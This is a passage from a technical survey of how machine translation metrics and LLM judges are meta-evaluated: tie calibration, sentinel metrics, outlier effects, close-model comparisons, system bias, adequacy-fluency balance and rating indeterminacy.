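The second result for each language pair in 2023 was a form of pairwise accuracy introduced in *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023). It compares only translations of the same source, so predicting which sources are difficult to translate doesn't help a metric. *Ties Matter* proposed it because annotators using MQM often give two translations the same score. In the 2022 English to German data, 53% of pairs were tied, mostly because neither translation had any errors.

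The versions of Kendall correlation that WMT had used gave no credit for predicting these ties, and a developer could exploit them. When a metric gives every translation of a source the same score, the correlation for that source is undefined, and the organizers' software left it out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded MetricX's scores to a few values. This removed many of the difficult sources from the average and raised MetricX's correlation substantially, although the metric had become less informative.

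Their replacement counts a pair as correct if the metric orders it as the humans do, or if both call it a tie:

accuracy = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

C is the number of pairs that the humans and the metric order the same way, and D is the number they order in opposite ways. T_h counts pairs tied only by the humans, T_m those tied only by the metric, and T_hm those tied by both. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, six translations have human error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which agrees with the humans on 14 of the 15 pairs, an accuracy of 0.93. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which agrees on only nine, an accuracy of 0.60. Yet the Kendall correlation that WMT was then using is nearly the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77.

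The new formula is a problem for continuous metrics, which can output any number in a range and so almost never produce exact ties. In the same English-to-German data, MetricX tied 0.7% of pairs, while a GPT-4 version of GEMBA tied about 70%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. For each metric, the procedure selects the ε that gives the highest accuracy on the test set itself.

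Deutsch and colleagues argued that this was fair because every metric gets the same treatment. But a threshold can only add ties, so it can't remove the ones that a metric with few distinct scores already has. Perrella and colleagues demonstrated the problem with another kind of probe, adding tiny random noise to the scores of GEMBA-MQM and of MaTESe, another metric with few distinct scores. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores, so it only broke ties at random, which a fair procedure should not reward.

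A rough calculation shows why adding noise to a metric can raise its score. Suppose GEMBA-MQM ties 100 pairs and humans tie 24 of them. GEMBA-MQM is right about those 24. A noisy copy with the tie threshold at zero orders all 100 pairs at random. It is wrong about the 24 ties but right about half of the other 76, for a total of 38. Breaking ties at random helps whenever humans tie fewer than a third of the pairs that the metric ties. If they tie more than that, calibration can raise the threshold and restore the original ties, so the noisy copy loses almost nothing.

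To test this, Perrella and colleagues removed pairs from the 2023 data to vary the share of human ties. When ties were rare, the noisy copies clearly beat the originals. With no human ties, noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the metrics they compared, and the original second to last. As the share rose, the scores of copies and originals converged. For the two original metrics, the best threshold stayed at zero until humans tied 39% of pairs. In real WMT data from 2020 to 2023, the share of human ties ranged from 15% to 53%, so the choice of test set can help or hurt a whole class of metrics.

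Perrella and colleagues also tried a holdout, setting the thresholds on 20% of the data and measuring accuracy on the rest. Continuous metrics kept their advantage when both parts had a similar share of ties. When the shares differed greatly, those metrics did worse, because their thresholds fitted the wrong share more closely. The thresholds fit the share of ties, which stays the same in a random holdout. Chance matters less, because the full Chinese-to-English set has more than 120,000 pairs. They still prefer a holdout to calibrating on the test set, but offer no fully fair solution. They suggest studying what a given score difference means for each metric and fixing the tie ranges in advance.

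### Changes to the WMT ranking

In 2024 the organizers dropped Pearson correlation, reasoning that people use metrics mainly to rank systems or translations. They kept accuracy with ties for segments, still fitting its thresholds on the test set, and entered all three sentinels in the official ranking. Freitag and colleagues report that the source-only and reference-only sentinels came last, with an average of 0.513. The translation-only sentinel came 12th of 26 with 0.650, ahead of CometKiwi, a trained metric that reads both the source and the translation.

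In some of these comparisons, a high accuracy is little evidence of a metric's quality. The source-only sentinel ties every pair, so its accuracy equals the share of human ties. For English to Spanish, that was 0.680, while the best of the 26 metrics had 0.689. Nearly all the information about a metric's quality there is in how far it exceeds 0.680, which is less than one percentage point even for the best metric.

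For whole systems, the organizers adopted soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the p-values from human and metric scores. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) obtains each p-value by shuffling scores. In each of 1,000 rounds, a program randomly swaps or keeps the scores of the two systems being compared for every source segment, then recalculates the difference between the systems' averages. The p-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one.

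This makes the ranking more precise. In the 2022 English-to-German data, plain pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, including a five-way tie, while the soft version gave each metric a different value. Averaged over six data sets, the soft version also found 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics. Its ranking changed less when Thompson and colleagues left out some of the translation systems. The measure has since spread beyond the competition, and *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) uses it as its main one.

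A precise measure doesn't necessarily reward the right thing, and Thompson and colleagues note that nobody knows the true ranking of metrics. Every system translates the same texts, so source difficulty is not an issue. But the translation-only sentinel did well at the system level in 2024, with 0.822 for English to German, compared with 0.750 for chrF and 0.732 for CometKiwi. This is likely because more fluent systems also tend to translate more accurately. The sentinel scored only 0.610 for Japanese to Chinese, though, so fluency is not always a good substitute for accuracy. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) examines the balance between the two in human ratings.

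The source-only sentinel had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.406 for English to German, although its score should never be below 0.5. It can't distinguish any two systems, so its p-values should all be 0.5, which would guarantee that minimum. The probable cause is that every shuffled difference is zero, which the calculation counts as "at least as large" as the real difference of zero, making every p-value 1. This hardly affects ordinary metrics, which almost never give two systems identical scores on every segment.

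Lavie and colleagues kept the source-only and translation-only sentinels for the 2025 round and report that both "rank lowly throughout". Both do rank low overall, but on single segments in the 14 language pairs with references, the translation-only sentinel averaged 0.494, higher than all 12 general-purpose language models that the organizers prompted as judges. The best of those models, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.489.

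Tie calibration may be part of the reason. Most of the 2025 ratings used ESA, whose slider produces few ties. Judging by the source-only sentinel's 0.193, humans probably tied only about a fifth of pairs. Prompted judges often repeat the same few scores, which counts against them when human ties are rare. Freitag and colleagues suggested this explanation in 2024, when a version of GEMBA ranked lower against ESA ratings than against MQM. Adding noise to GPT-4.1's scores, as Perrella and colleagues did with GEMBA-MQM's, would show how much of its low result comes from ties.

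### Correlating differences instead of scores

Accuracy with ties also ignores the size of differences. A metric that prefers the worse of two translations gets the same penalty whether that translation has a misplaced comma or is nonsense. Grouped Pearson correlation has a related weakness. If all the translations of a sentence are perfect except for one with a misplaced comma, that comma alone determines the sentence's correlation, which counts as much as any other sentence's.

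Dilanni and Deutsch propose pairwise difference correlation as a remedy. For every pair of translations of the same source, they take the difference in metric scores, Δm, and the difference in human scores, Δh. They then pool these differences from all sources and compute a single Pearson correlation. Each pair enters in both directions, so the differences average zero and the formula reduces to

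r = Σ(Δm · Δh) / √(Σ(Δm)² · Σ(Δh)²)

In the example with systems X and Y, this is 1 for the comparing metric. The source-only metric's differences are all zero, which Dilanni and Deutsch count as no correlation.

On the 2024 data, the new measure does put the source-only sentinel at or near the bottom for all three language pairs, with a score of zero. Results for the translation-only sentinel are less consistent:

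| Rank of translation-only sentinel, out of 26 | Accuracy with ties | Pairwise difference correlation |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 6th | 16th |
| Japanese to Chinese | 12th | 21st |
| English to Spanish | 10th | 7th |

Dilanni and Deutsch consider the Spanish result less reliable because so many of those translations had perfect human scores.

Further probes explain the German result. Each is an imaginary metric that detects one category of error perfectly and misses all others. The English-to-German data contain 1,884 punctuation errors, which lower scores by 262 points in total, and 39 translations too garbled to mark up, which lower them by 975. Accuracy with ties ranks the perfect punctuation detector third of 23 and the garble detector 16th. Pairwise difference correlation, the new measure, ranks them 15th and second because it gives more weight to severe errors. Accuracy with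 ties favours metrics that catch many small errors, which may be why a metric limited to fluency scores well under it. However, a single extreme score can distort pairwise difference correlation.

A low rank for the sentinels is weaker evidence for the new measure than it looks. The source-only sentinel should score zero among translations of the same source, but no one knows where the translation-only sentinel should rank, because fluency is part of quality. If researchers choose meta-metrics because they rank it low, that sentinel becomes a validation target too, and a measure that ignored fluency would do very well.

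Testing with human re-ratings avoids this problem. For English to German in 2023, Dilanni and Deutsch entered the two later rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics. Pairwise difference correlation ranked these ratings first and second, ahead of every automatic metric, while accuracy with ties ranked them fifth and eighth. This result favours pairwise difference correlation if a second annotator following the same guidelines is a better judge of translations than the best metric.

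## Re-analyses that change which systems are compared

An evaluator's agreement with human ratings depends partly on which AI systems it has to tell apart. Researchers can test this by recalculating the agreement for a different set of systems, using the same ratings and evaluator scores. At WMT in 2019, leading metrics had a correlation of about 0.9 with human ratings across all the translation systems. When the organisers kept only the four best systems, the correlations for seven of 18 language pairs fell towards zero or became negative.

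In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found no consistent trend between the quality of systems and how well metrics correlate with human scores, although metrics had seemed to work on bad systems and fail on good ones. They calculated correlations for four systems at a time, moving from the worst to the best. For German to English, BLEU, an old metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, had a correlation of 1 with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. Four systems of similar quality are too few for a stable correlation. Mathur and colleagues considered the high correlations over all systems a more serious problem.

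### How one bad system raises a correlation

Suppose a metric scores six translation systems, and system F is much worse than the rest.

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 61 |
| B | 79 | 58 |
| C | 80 | 60 |
| D | 81 | 62 |
| E | 82 | 59 |
| F | 60 | 40 |

Among A to E, the Pearson correlation is 0. Including F raises it to 0.97, although the metric still can't help choose among the five good systems. If the metric had wrongly given F a score of 80, the correlation would have been −0.97. Kendall's τ, which ignores the size of differences, rises only from 0 to 0.33, because F adds five correctly ordered pairs to the existing ten, of which five are ordered correctly and five incorrectly.

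An outlier can also be hard to detect because it inflates the standard deviation. F, for example, is only 2.0 standard deviations below the average human score. Mathur and colleagues therefore divide each system's distance from the median human score by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They drop systems with a result above 2.5, and F's result is 8.8. They apply the rule only to human scores, since a system on which humans and the metric disagree may be evidence of a metric error.

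The rule removed two of the 22 English-to-German systems. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81, while that of ESIM, a trained metric, fell from 0.99 to 0.93, which widened the gap between them from 0.02 to 0.12. The correlation of YiSi-2, which compares a translation with its source text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. For Gujarati to English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 because BLEU had scored the outlier too high.

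### Judges and similar models

Developers often validate a judge on models of very different ability and then use it to compare two versions of the same model. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) tested eight evaluators of chat models for this problem, using the Chatbot Arena leaderboard as the validation target. In AlpacaEval, one of the best known, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, and a later version corrects for answer length.

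For each evaluator, Xu and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ over all pairs of models, and again over only the pairs whose scores on that evaluator differed by less than a set margin. They based the margin on the improvements that recent papers typically report, and set it at 0.5 points for MT-bench, which scores answers out of ten, and 2 points for the other evaluators in this table.

| Evaluator | τ, all pairs | τ, close pairs |
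|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| MT-bench | 0.79 | 0.35 |

With ties excluded, AlpacaEval ranks 93% of all model pairs in the same order as Arena's users, but only 60% of the close pairs. A gain of less than two points is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved.

AlpacaEval doesn't have to be worse at judging similar models for this to happen. Suppose its scores and the Arena ratings are normally distributed, and its errors are equally large for all models. An overall τ of 0.87 then corresponds to a Pearson correlation r of sin(0.87 × π/2), or 0.98. The probability that AlpacaEval correctly orders two models whose scores differ by d points is

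Φ( r·d / (s · √(2(1 − r²))) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the scores. The win rates that Xu and colleagues list for 20 of the models give an s of about 11.6.

| Score difference | Predicted τ | Observed τ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Under 5 points | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Under 10 points | 0.71 | 0.73 |

This rough model predicts almost all of the fall. AlpacaEval seems to make errors of about the same size throughout, and the differences between similar models are small compared with those errors. The failure comes from using the judge for finer comparisons, since a judge accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones may not be able to detect a two-point gain.

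### The choice of reference model

Xu and colleagues also varied the reference model. If the reference is much stronger than both models under test, both lose nearly every comparison, so their scores barely differ. Suppose two models are 50 Arena points apart. Against a reference halfway between them, they would win 54% and 46% of comparisons. Against a reference 400 points above the better one, they would win 9% and 7%. With 805 prompts, the first gap in win rates is about 2.9 standard errors and the second about 1.6.

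Human votes show this pattern to some extent. Using 55,000 votes released by Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues ranked models by their win rate against a single reference and tried ten references in turn. The version of GPT-4 that AlpacaEval uses as its reference gave the ranking closest to Arena's for models in the top quarter. But it did worst over all models, with a τ of 0.40, compared with 0.58 for the best reference. Each reference had only about 80 votes per opponent on average, so a typical win rate was uncertain by almost six percentage points, which probably lowered all the correlations.

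The pattern was less clear with AlpacaEval's own judge. Xu and colleagues tested 20 references on 46 models and found that the weakest references generally gave the most accurate rankings within a given quarter. They concluded that there is no clear strategy for choosing a reference. Their claim that a single reference works only within a certain range of ability is therefore supported mainly by the human votes.

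Using several references might help, but the evidence is weak. WildBench, another of the evaluators, averages results against three references of different strength. For pairs less than two points apart, its τ was 0.46, while each reference used alone gave a τ between −0.43 and 0. In the scores that Xu and colleagues list, the 0.46 comes from only 11 pairs, of which WildBench ordered eight correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine. Xu and colleagues also tried mixing references in AlpacaEval without increasing the number of comparisons, and found no consistent improvement.

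### Metrics that treat systems unequally

An automated metric may also overrate some systems relative to others. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) proposes a measure of this called SysDep. The paper first uses translations from all systems to fit a single curve that converts metric scores into expected human scores. For each system, it then averages the converted scores and subtracts the system's actual average human score. A positive difference means that the metric overrates the system. SysDep is the largest difference minus the smallest.

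They applied it to XCOMET on the 2023 Chinese-to-English data. Human scores here are negative MQM totals, so higher is better.

| System | Human average | Converted XCOMET average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT (best) | −2.10 | −2.92 | −0.82 |
| ONLINE-M (12th) | −5.43 | −4.91 | +0.53 |
| NLLB-Greedy (15th, last) | −6.57 | −4.58 | +2.00 |

SysDep is 2.82 (2.00 + 0.82). An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponds to an average human score of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT translations and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy translations.

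Part of this would happen even with a metric that treated all systems alike. Any inaccurate metric pulls the converted scores towards the overall average, so good systems look underrated and bad ones overrated. A metric that assigned random numbers would have no bias towards any system, but its SysDep would be about 4.47, the gap between the best and worst human averages, so SysDep reflects ordinary inaccuracy as well as bias. BLEU's SysDep is 4.23, and the lowest of any metric is 1.58, for GEMBA-MQM.

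XCOMET probably favours NLLB-Greedy's translations over ONLINE-M's. Humans scored NLLB-Greedy more than a point below ONLINE-M, but XCOMET ranks NLLB-Greedy 12th and ONLINE-M last. Random errors don't explain this reversal, because they should mostly cancel over the 1,976 segments that XCOMET scored for each system.

To check for noise in the human ratings, von Däniken and colleagues randomly split a single system's ratings in half ten times and treated the 20 halves as separate systems. The largest SysDep that any system produced for XCOMET was 0.68, far below 2.82. For English to German, with 460 rated segments per system instead of 1,177, the corresponding figures were 2.44 and 2.83, so noise could account for much more of the result.

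### Recognizing error-free translations

A re-analysis can also narrow the comparison to good translations instead of good systems. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) examined WMT data from 2022 and 2023 in which annotators found no errors in 19% to 63% of translations, depending on the data set. For English to German in 2023, they calculated Spearman correlations, which use ranks instead of scores.

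| Metric | All translations pooled | Grouped by source | Grouped, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Grouping by source removes the credit for predicting difficulty, which the sentinel metrics exploited. The further fall in the last column is partly arithmetical because the remaining human scores span less than five points and many are tied.

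Many users only need to know whether a translation is safe to publish and don't need a ranking of good translations. Agrawal and colleagues therefore checked whether 15 metrics gave error-free translations a score of at least 0.99 out of 1, and nine did not. This is a strict test, because a metric that gave 0.9 to every flawless translation and less to all others would fail it, even though a user could identify the flawless ones by lowering the cut-off to 0.9.

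GEMBA-MQM had the best balance between finding error-free translations and avoiding false approvals, but it often found no errors in GPT-4's translations where humans had marked some. Self-preference is a plausible explanation, since GEMBA-MQM itself runs on GPT-4. Another possibility is that some metrics overrate GPT-4's style whichever model they run on. Results from von Däniken and colleagues are consistent with this. For Chinese to English, both GEMBA-MQM and XCOMET, which doesn't use GPT-4, rank GPT-4 above Lan-BridgeMT, contrary to the human ranking.

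In 2026, WMT made the detection of error-free segments a separate task. A segment counts as error-free if annotators marked no errors in it and gave it a score of at least 85 out of 100. Entrants label each segment yes or no, without seeing a reference translation. The main meta-metric is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

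TP counts the segments correctly labelled as error-free, and TN counts those correctly labelled as containing errors. FP counts segments with errors that the evaluator approved, and FN counts error-free segments that it rejected. Suppose 200 of 1,000 segments are error-free, and an evaluator approves 150, of which 100 really are error-free. Its accuracy is 85%, only slightly better than the 80% it would get by rejecting everything. Its MCC is 0.49, whereas the MCC for rejecting everything is usually counted as zero because the formula gives 0/0. WMT planned to include an evaluator that rejects everything as a baseline. An evaluator with a respectable MCC can still be unreliable in practice, since a third of the segments approved in this example contain errors.

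WMT (2026) also planned to enter systems from its error-marking task automatically, counting a segment as error-free if the system marked nothing in it. Entrants who start from a quality score need a cut-off, and WMT provided no training data specific to the task. It warned that the threshold of 85 depends on how annotators use the scale. A cut-off tuned on old ratings can therefore fail on new ones even if the evaluator still ranks translations just as well. Garland and Berger counted a segment as error-free if either of its two annotators had marked no errors and the average score was high enough.

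### Agreement on systems and on single answers

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, cite Mehri and Eskenazi's study of conversational systems, in which the Spearman correlation between system rankings was 1, but agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric.

An evaluator that is unreliable on single answers can still rank systems correctly, because averaging over many answers reduces its random error. Suppose the standard deviation of that error on each answer is three times the standard deviation of quality, so that the evaluator's correlation with quality on single answers is only 0.32. Over 1,000 answers per system, the standard error of the difference between two system averages is √(2 × 9/1,000), or 0.13 standard deviations of quality. The evaluator will almost always correctly order two systems that are half a standard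 deviation apart, but if they are 0.05 apart, it will be right only about 65% of the time. A perfect ranking of widely separated systems is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can judge single answers or order similar systems.

The order of two evaluators can also reverse between the system level and the segment level. In the 2026 WMT results quoted in *Hy-MT3*, a prompted judge called gemba-poly had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.884 on systems, ahead of COMET's 0.862. On segments, its pairwise difference correlation was 0.510, behind COMET's 0.610. A company choosing between translation systems would therefore have reason to use a different evaluator from a company filtering individual translations.

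Dietz and colleagues recommend checking agreement on individual labels as well as on systems. They also warn that researchers often validate judges on older systems, which were the best available when the test data was collected. A judge that ranks those systems correctly may still fail to recognize better ones built in new ways.

### Whether similar systems are hard for people too

Low agreement on similar systems may partly reflect errors in the human ratings. Suppose the ratings order 80% of close pairs correctly, and an evaluator agrees with them on 60%. If the evaluator's errors are independent of the ratings' errors, the evaluator orders 67% of the pairs correctly, because 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.6.

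This objection is substantial for single translations. The ten annotators in *Hy-MT3* matched the expert-revised verdict little more than half the time. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100, though some of this spread comes from annotators who are stricter throughout, which doesn't affect which translation they prefer. TransRubric's scores varied by 3.3 points between runs, but a judge can make the same mistake in every run.

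The objection is weaker for whole systems, because their scores average many ratings. If each rating had an independent error of 15.6 points, about 1,900 ratings per system would be enough to detect a one-point difference at two standard errors. In 2019, WMT typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system where it had enough annotators.

Mathur and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the statistical significance of human and metric differences across 1,362 pairs of systems. When BLEU scores did not differ significantly, human ratings did in half of the pairs. Noisy ratings are unlikely to explain those cases, because people could tell the systems apart. When BLEU scores differed significantly by up to three points, more than half of the pairs showed no significant difference in human ratings. Those systems may have been equally good, or there may have been too few ratings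 to separate them. More than half of each metric's errors were common to all five metrics tested. Either mistakes in the human ratings or biases shared by the metrics would produce this overlap.

With 5,000 votes per model in fairly even matches, the difference between two Chatbot Arena ratings has a standard error of about seven points. The three close pairs that WildBench ordered differently from Arena were 15, 21 and 33 Arena points apart. With that many votes, sampling error would rarely reverse the order of the last two pairs. But more votes wouldn't remove biases that Arena's users share, so a disagreement could still be the users' mistake.

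A test with a known answer can also rule out noisy labels. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) reports that language-model evaluators fell well short of perfect accuracy even when the correct outcome was unambiguous, and had trouble separating candidates of similar quality. The researchers expected stronger models, such as GPT-4, to do better.

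## Re-analyses that change what human raters are asked

Human labels depend on what researchers ask raters and on how they count the answers. Changing either can change which evaluator ranks first, even if the raters are careful and the evaluators' scores stay the same.

### Adequacy and fluency in translation

In translation research, adequacy is how well a translation keeps the meaning of its source, and fluency is how grammatical and natural it is. MQM annotators give each error a category, so researchers can separate the two without collecting new ratings. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* splits the total penalty into an adequacy penalty and a fluency penalty for five WMT data sets from 2023 and 2024. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, depending on the data set, one system is better on adequacy and the other on fluency, so no metric can rank those pairs the way both penalties do.

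WMT compares metrics with the total penalty, which mostly follows whichever component varies more between systems. Suppose three systems have these average penalties:

| System | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Q | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| R | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |

The total ranks P first and R last, as adequacy does, so a metric that measures only meaning ranks every pair correctly. Fluency gives the opposite order, so a metric that measures only fluency ranks every pair incorrectly. If the adequacy penalties were 3.00, 3.05 and 3.10 instead, the totals would be 4.20, 4.05 and 3.90, and the fluency metric would rank every pair correctly.

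In the WMT data, the adequacy penalty has an average variance of 0.36 between systems, compared with 0.12 for the fluency penalty. The total penalty ranks 96% of system pairs in the same order as adequacy and 76% in the same order as fluency. Adequacy may have more influence because annotators using the MQM scheme treat errors of meaning as more serious, or because the chosen systems happen to differ more in adequacy. The researchers kept the annotators' weighting, because it reflects expert opinion, and tried to remove the effect of the choice of systems.

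They built synthetic systems out of existing translations. If 15 systems have translated a set of sentences, then for each sentence the first synthetic system takes the translation with the lowest adequacy penalty, the second takes the next lowest, and so on. This produces 15 systems that differ widely in adequacy, and sorting by fluency penalty produces another 15. The ratio of variation between systems to variation within them was 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency among the original systems, and 93.6 and 72.4 among the synthetic ones.

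The researchers then ranked 13 metrics by pairwise accuracy on each set of systems. The last three metrics in this table are models they trained on earlier MQM annotations. The MetricX variant predicts the total penalty, AdequacyX only the adequacy penalty, and FluencyX only the fluency penalty.

| Metric | Original systems | Synthetic systems |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 0.889 (1st) | 0.805 (7th) |
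| MetricX variant | 0.862 (7th) | 0.833 (3rd) |
| AdequacyX | 0.881 (4th) | 0.847 (1st) |
| FluencyX | 0.697 (13th) | 0.676 (12th) |

CometKiwi XXL and the MetricX variant swapped places in the ranking. On the original pairs where adequacy and fluency disagree, CometKiwi matched adequacy 78% of the time and the MetricX variant 58%. The researchers conclude that a ranking favours metrics that lean towards adequacy or fluency in the same way as the test data, and that developers then pass this leaning on to new metrics.

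The balance between adequacy and fluency probably explains only part of this, though. AdequacyX was trained only on errors of meaning, yet it rose to first place on data meant to favour adequacy less, while FluencyX stayed near the bottom. One reason is that the total penalty still followed adequacy more closely among the synthetic systems, ordering 84% of pairs the same way as adequacy did and 59% the same way as fluency did. The sorting may also have side effects, since an error the annotator overlooked can put a translation in the best synthetic system. Such oversights mostly average out in a real system, but sorting collects them in the same few synthetic ones.

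### Choosing the balance openly

In *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, from September 2026, the lead researcher of the earlier study and a colleague stopped trying to remove the imbalance. They argue that if real translation systems differ mostly in adequacy, a good metric should detect those differences. WMT's systems are a small, filtered sample and the true mix is unknown, so nobody can say how much of the imbalance is a fault. They also criticize the synthetic systems as unrealistic. Sorting increases the variation between systems and, because the total variation in the scores is fixed, reduces the variation within each one. This distorts soft pairwise accuracy, whose p-values depend on the variation within systems.

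They propose keeping the real systems and giving them different weights. The balance is

β = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_f²)

where σ_a² and σ_f² are the weighted variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency penalties. For P, Q and R, with equal weights, β is 0.99. It falls to 0.06 when the adequacy penalties are nearly equal. The variances in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* imply a β of about 0.88 for Chinese to English in 2023 and 0.69 for English to German in 2024.

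A user picks a target for β, and an algorithm minimizes the sum of the squared weights to find the most even weights that reach it. The effective number of systems is one divided by that sum. For example, if two systems out of 15 shared all the weight equally, the effective number would be two, and the ranking would be nearly worthless.

To check that β works as intended, the researchers altered copies of real metrics by adding known amounts of the human adequacy signal and subtracting the same amounts of the fluency signal. On all 11 data sets, raising β made the meta-evaluation more likely to rank the adequacy-leaning copies higher.

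They then applied the method to several versions of MetricX and XCOMET. For Chinese to English in 2023, the order of the metrics changed repeatedly as β varied, although the effective number of systems never fell below 14 out of 15. Weights that close to equal can only reorder metrics whose scores were already close. For English to German in 2024, the order was largely stable. They chose these two data sets to show both outcomes, so the results don't indicate how often the balance matters.

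The method also can't create variety that the data lack, so the 2024 Japanese-to-Chinese data allow only a narrow range of balances between adequacy and fluency. Metric rankings change when some systems are left out at random, even with β fixed, and the researchers found that this balance is not the main cause of the instability.

The same β can have different effects on different data sets, so there is no standard value for legal texts or novels. The researchers suggest writing a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more accurate and the other slightly more natural, choosing the better one for the purpose, and adjusting β until the ranking favours metrics that score the chosen translations higher. This makes the choice explicit, but those few pairs then become a validation target too.

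### Labels when more than one answer is reasonable

Raters who must pick one label sometimes think two would be reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead developers to choose the wrong LLM judge. The paper compares forced-choice labels, where a rater picks one option, with response sets, where a rater selects every option that seems reasonable.

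Suppose ten people rate whether a comment is toxic. Three would accept only "toxic", three would accept only "not toxic", and four would accept either but choose "not toxic" if they had to pick one. Two judges, J and K, each rate the same comment ten times. J accepts "toxic" only, "not toxic" only, or either label as often as the people do, but chooses "toxic" when it would accept either. K never accepts both labels.

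| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either | Forced choice of "toxic" | "Toxic" is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Judge J | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Judge K | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The human raters' majority label is "not toxic". K agrees with it and J doesn't, so ordinary validation selects K. But suppose the platform's policy is to remove a comment if more than half of people would accept calling it toxic. More than half of the raters' response sets include "toxic", so this comment should be removed under the policy. J would remove it and K would keep it.

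The share of forced choices for "toxic" is

P(chooses "toxic") = P(only "toxic") + s × P(either)

where s is the probability that a rater who accepts both labels picks "toxic". For the people s is 0, which gives 0.3, and for J it is 1, which gives 0.7. Forced choices reveal only the left-hand side, so they can't separate the people's opinions from K's. Using the full split of votes instead of the majority doesn't help, because K's split is identical to the people's. Neither do more raters. K is in a similar position to evaluator B in the earlier bias calculation, which gained credit by sharing the annotators' quirk. A third option for raters who accept both labels would solve the problem here.

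Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, factuality, helpfulness and relevance. They measured how well the chosen judge did at two jobs. In content filtering, a judge decides which outputs to allow, and its score is how often it agrees with the human raters. In prevalence estimation, a judge estimates how common a property is among a system's outputs, and its error is the difference between its estimate and the one from human ratings.

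Guerdan and colleagues found that, in the worst case, judges selected by agreement with forced-choice labels performed 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. In an example from the code documentation for their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks only fourth by forced-choice agreement. The test uses response sets to define the correct decision, which favors judges selected using them. It shows that forced-choice agreement can select a poor judge for a policy based on what people find acceptable, but not that a platform should have such a policy.

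An early version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows how much can depend on opinions that raters can't express in a forced choice. It compares five judges on Civil Comments, a data set of online comments with forced-choice toxicity ratings. The data set has no response sets, so the researchers varied the assumed share of raters choosing "not toxic" or "hard to say" who would also have accepted "toxic". For two of the judges, the table gives the proportion of filtering decisions that matched the human ratings under each assumption.

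| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Ordinary agreement selects Claude in every row because the forced choices never change. Claude is the right choice if the share is 20% or less, and the wrong one at 30% or more. Mistral's success is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that flagged every comment would get exactly these figures if the proportion of comments counting as toxic rose from 6% to 100%. By the last row, almost every comment may count as toxic, leaving a filter almost nothing to distinguish.

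Simulations in the early version suggest that careless ratings harm the choice of judge less than forced choices do. Human mistakes tend to lower every judge's agreement, so they often leave the ranking intact. Judges differ in how they handle ambiguous cases, and those differences can change the ranking.

Response sets take more work to collect than forced choices when a task has many options, but they may be easier when there are only two or three. Developers who already have forced-choice data can keep using it, because the documentation says that about 100 items with both kinds of rating are enough to reconstruct the response sets reasonably well. If that is impractical, Guerdan and colleagues recommend using Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the judge's full distribution of answers with the raters'. In the example above, this would still favour K.

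### When a single majority label is the right target

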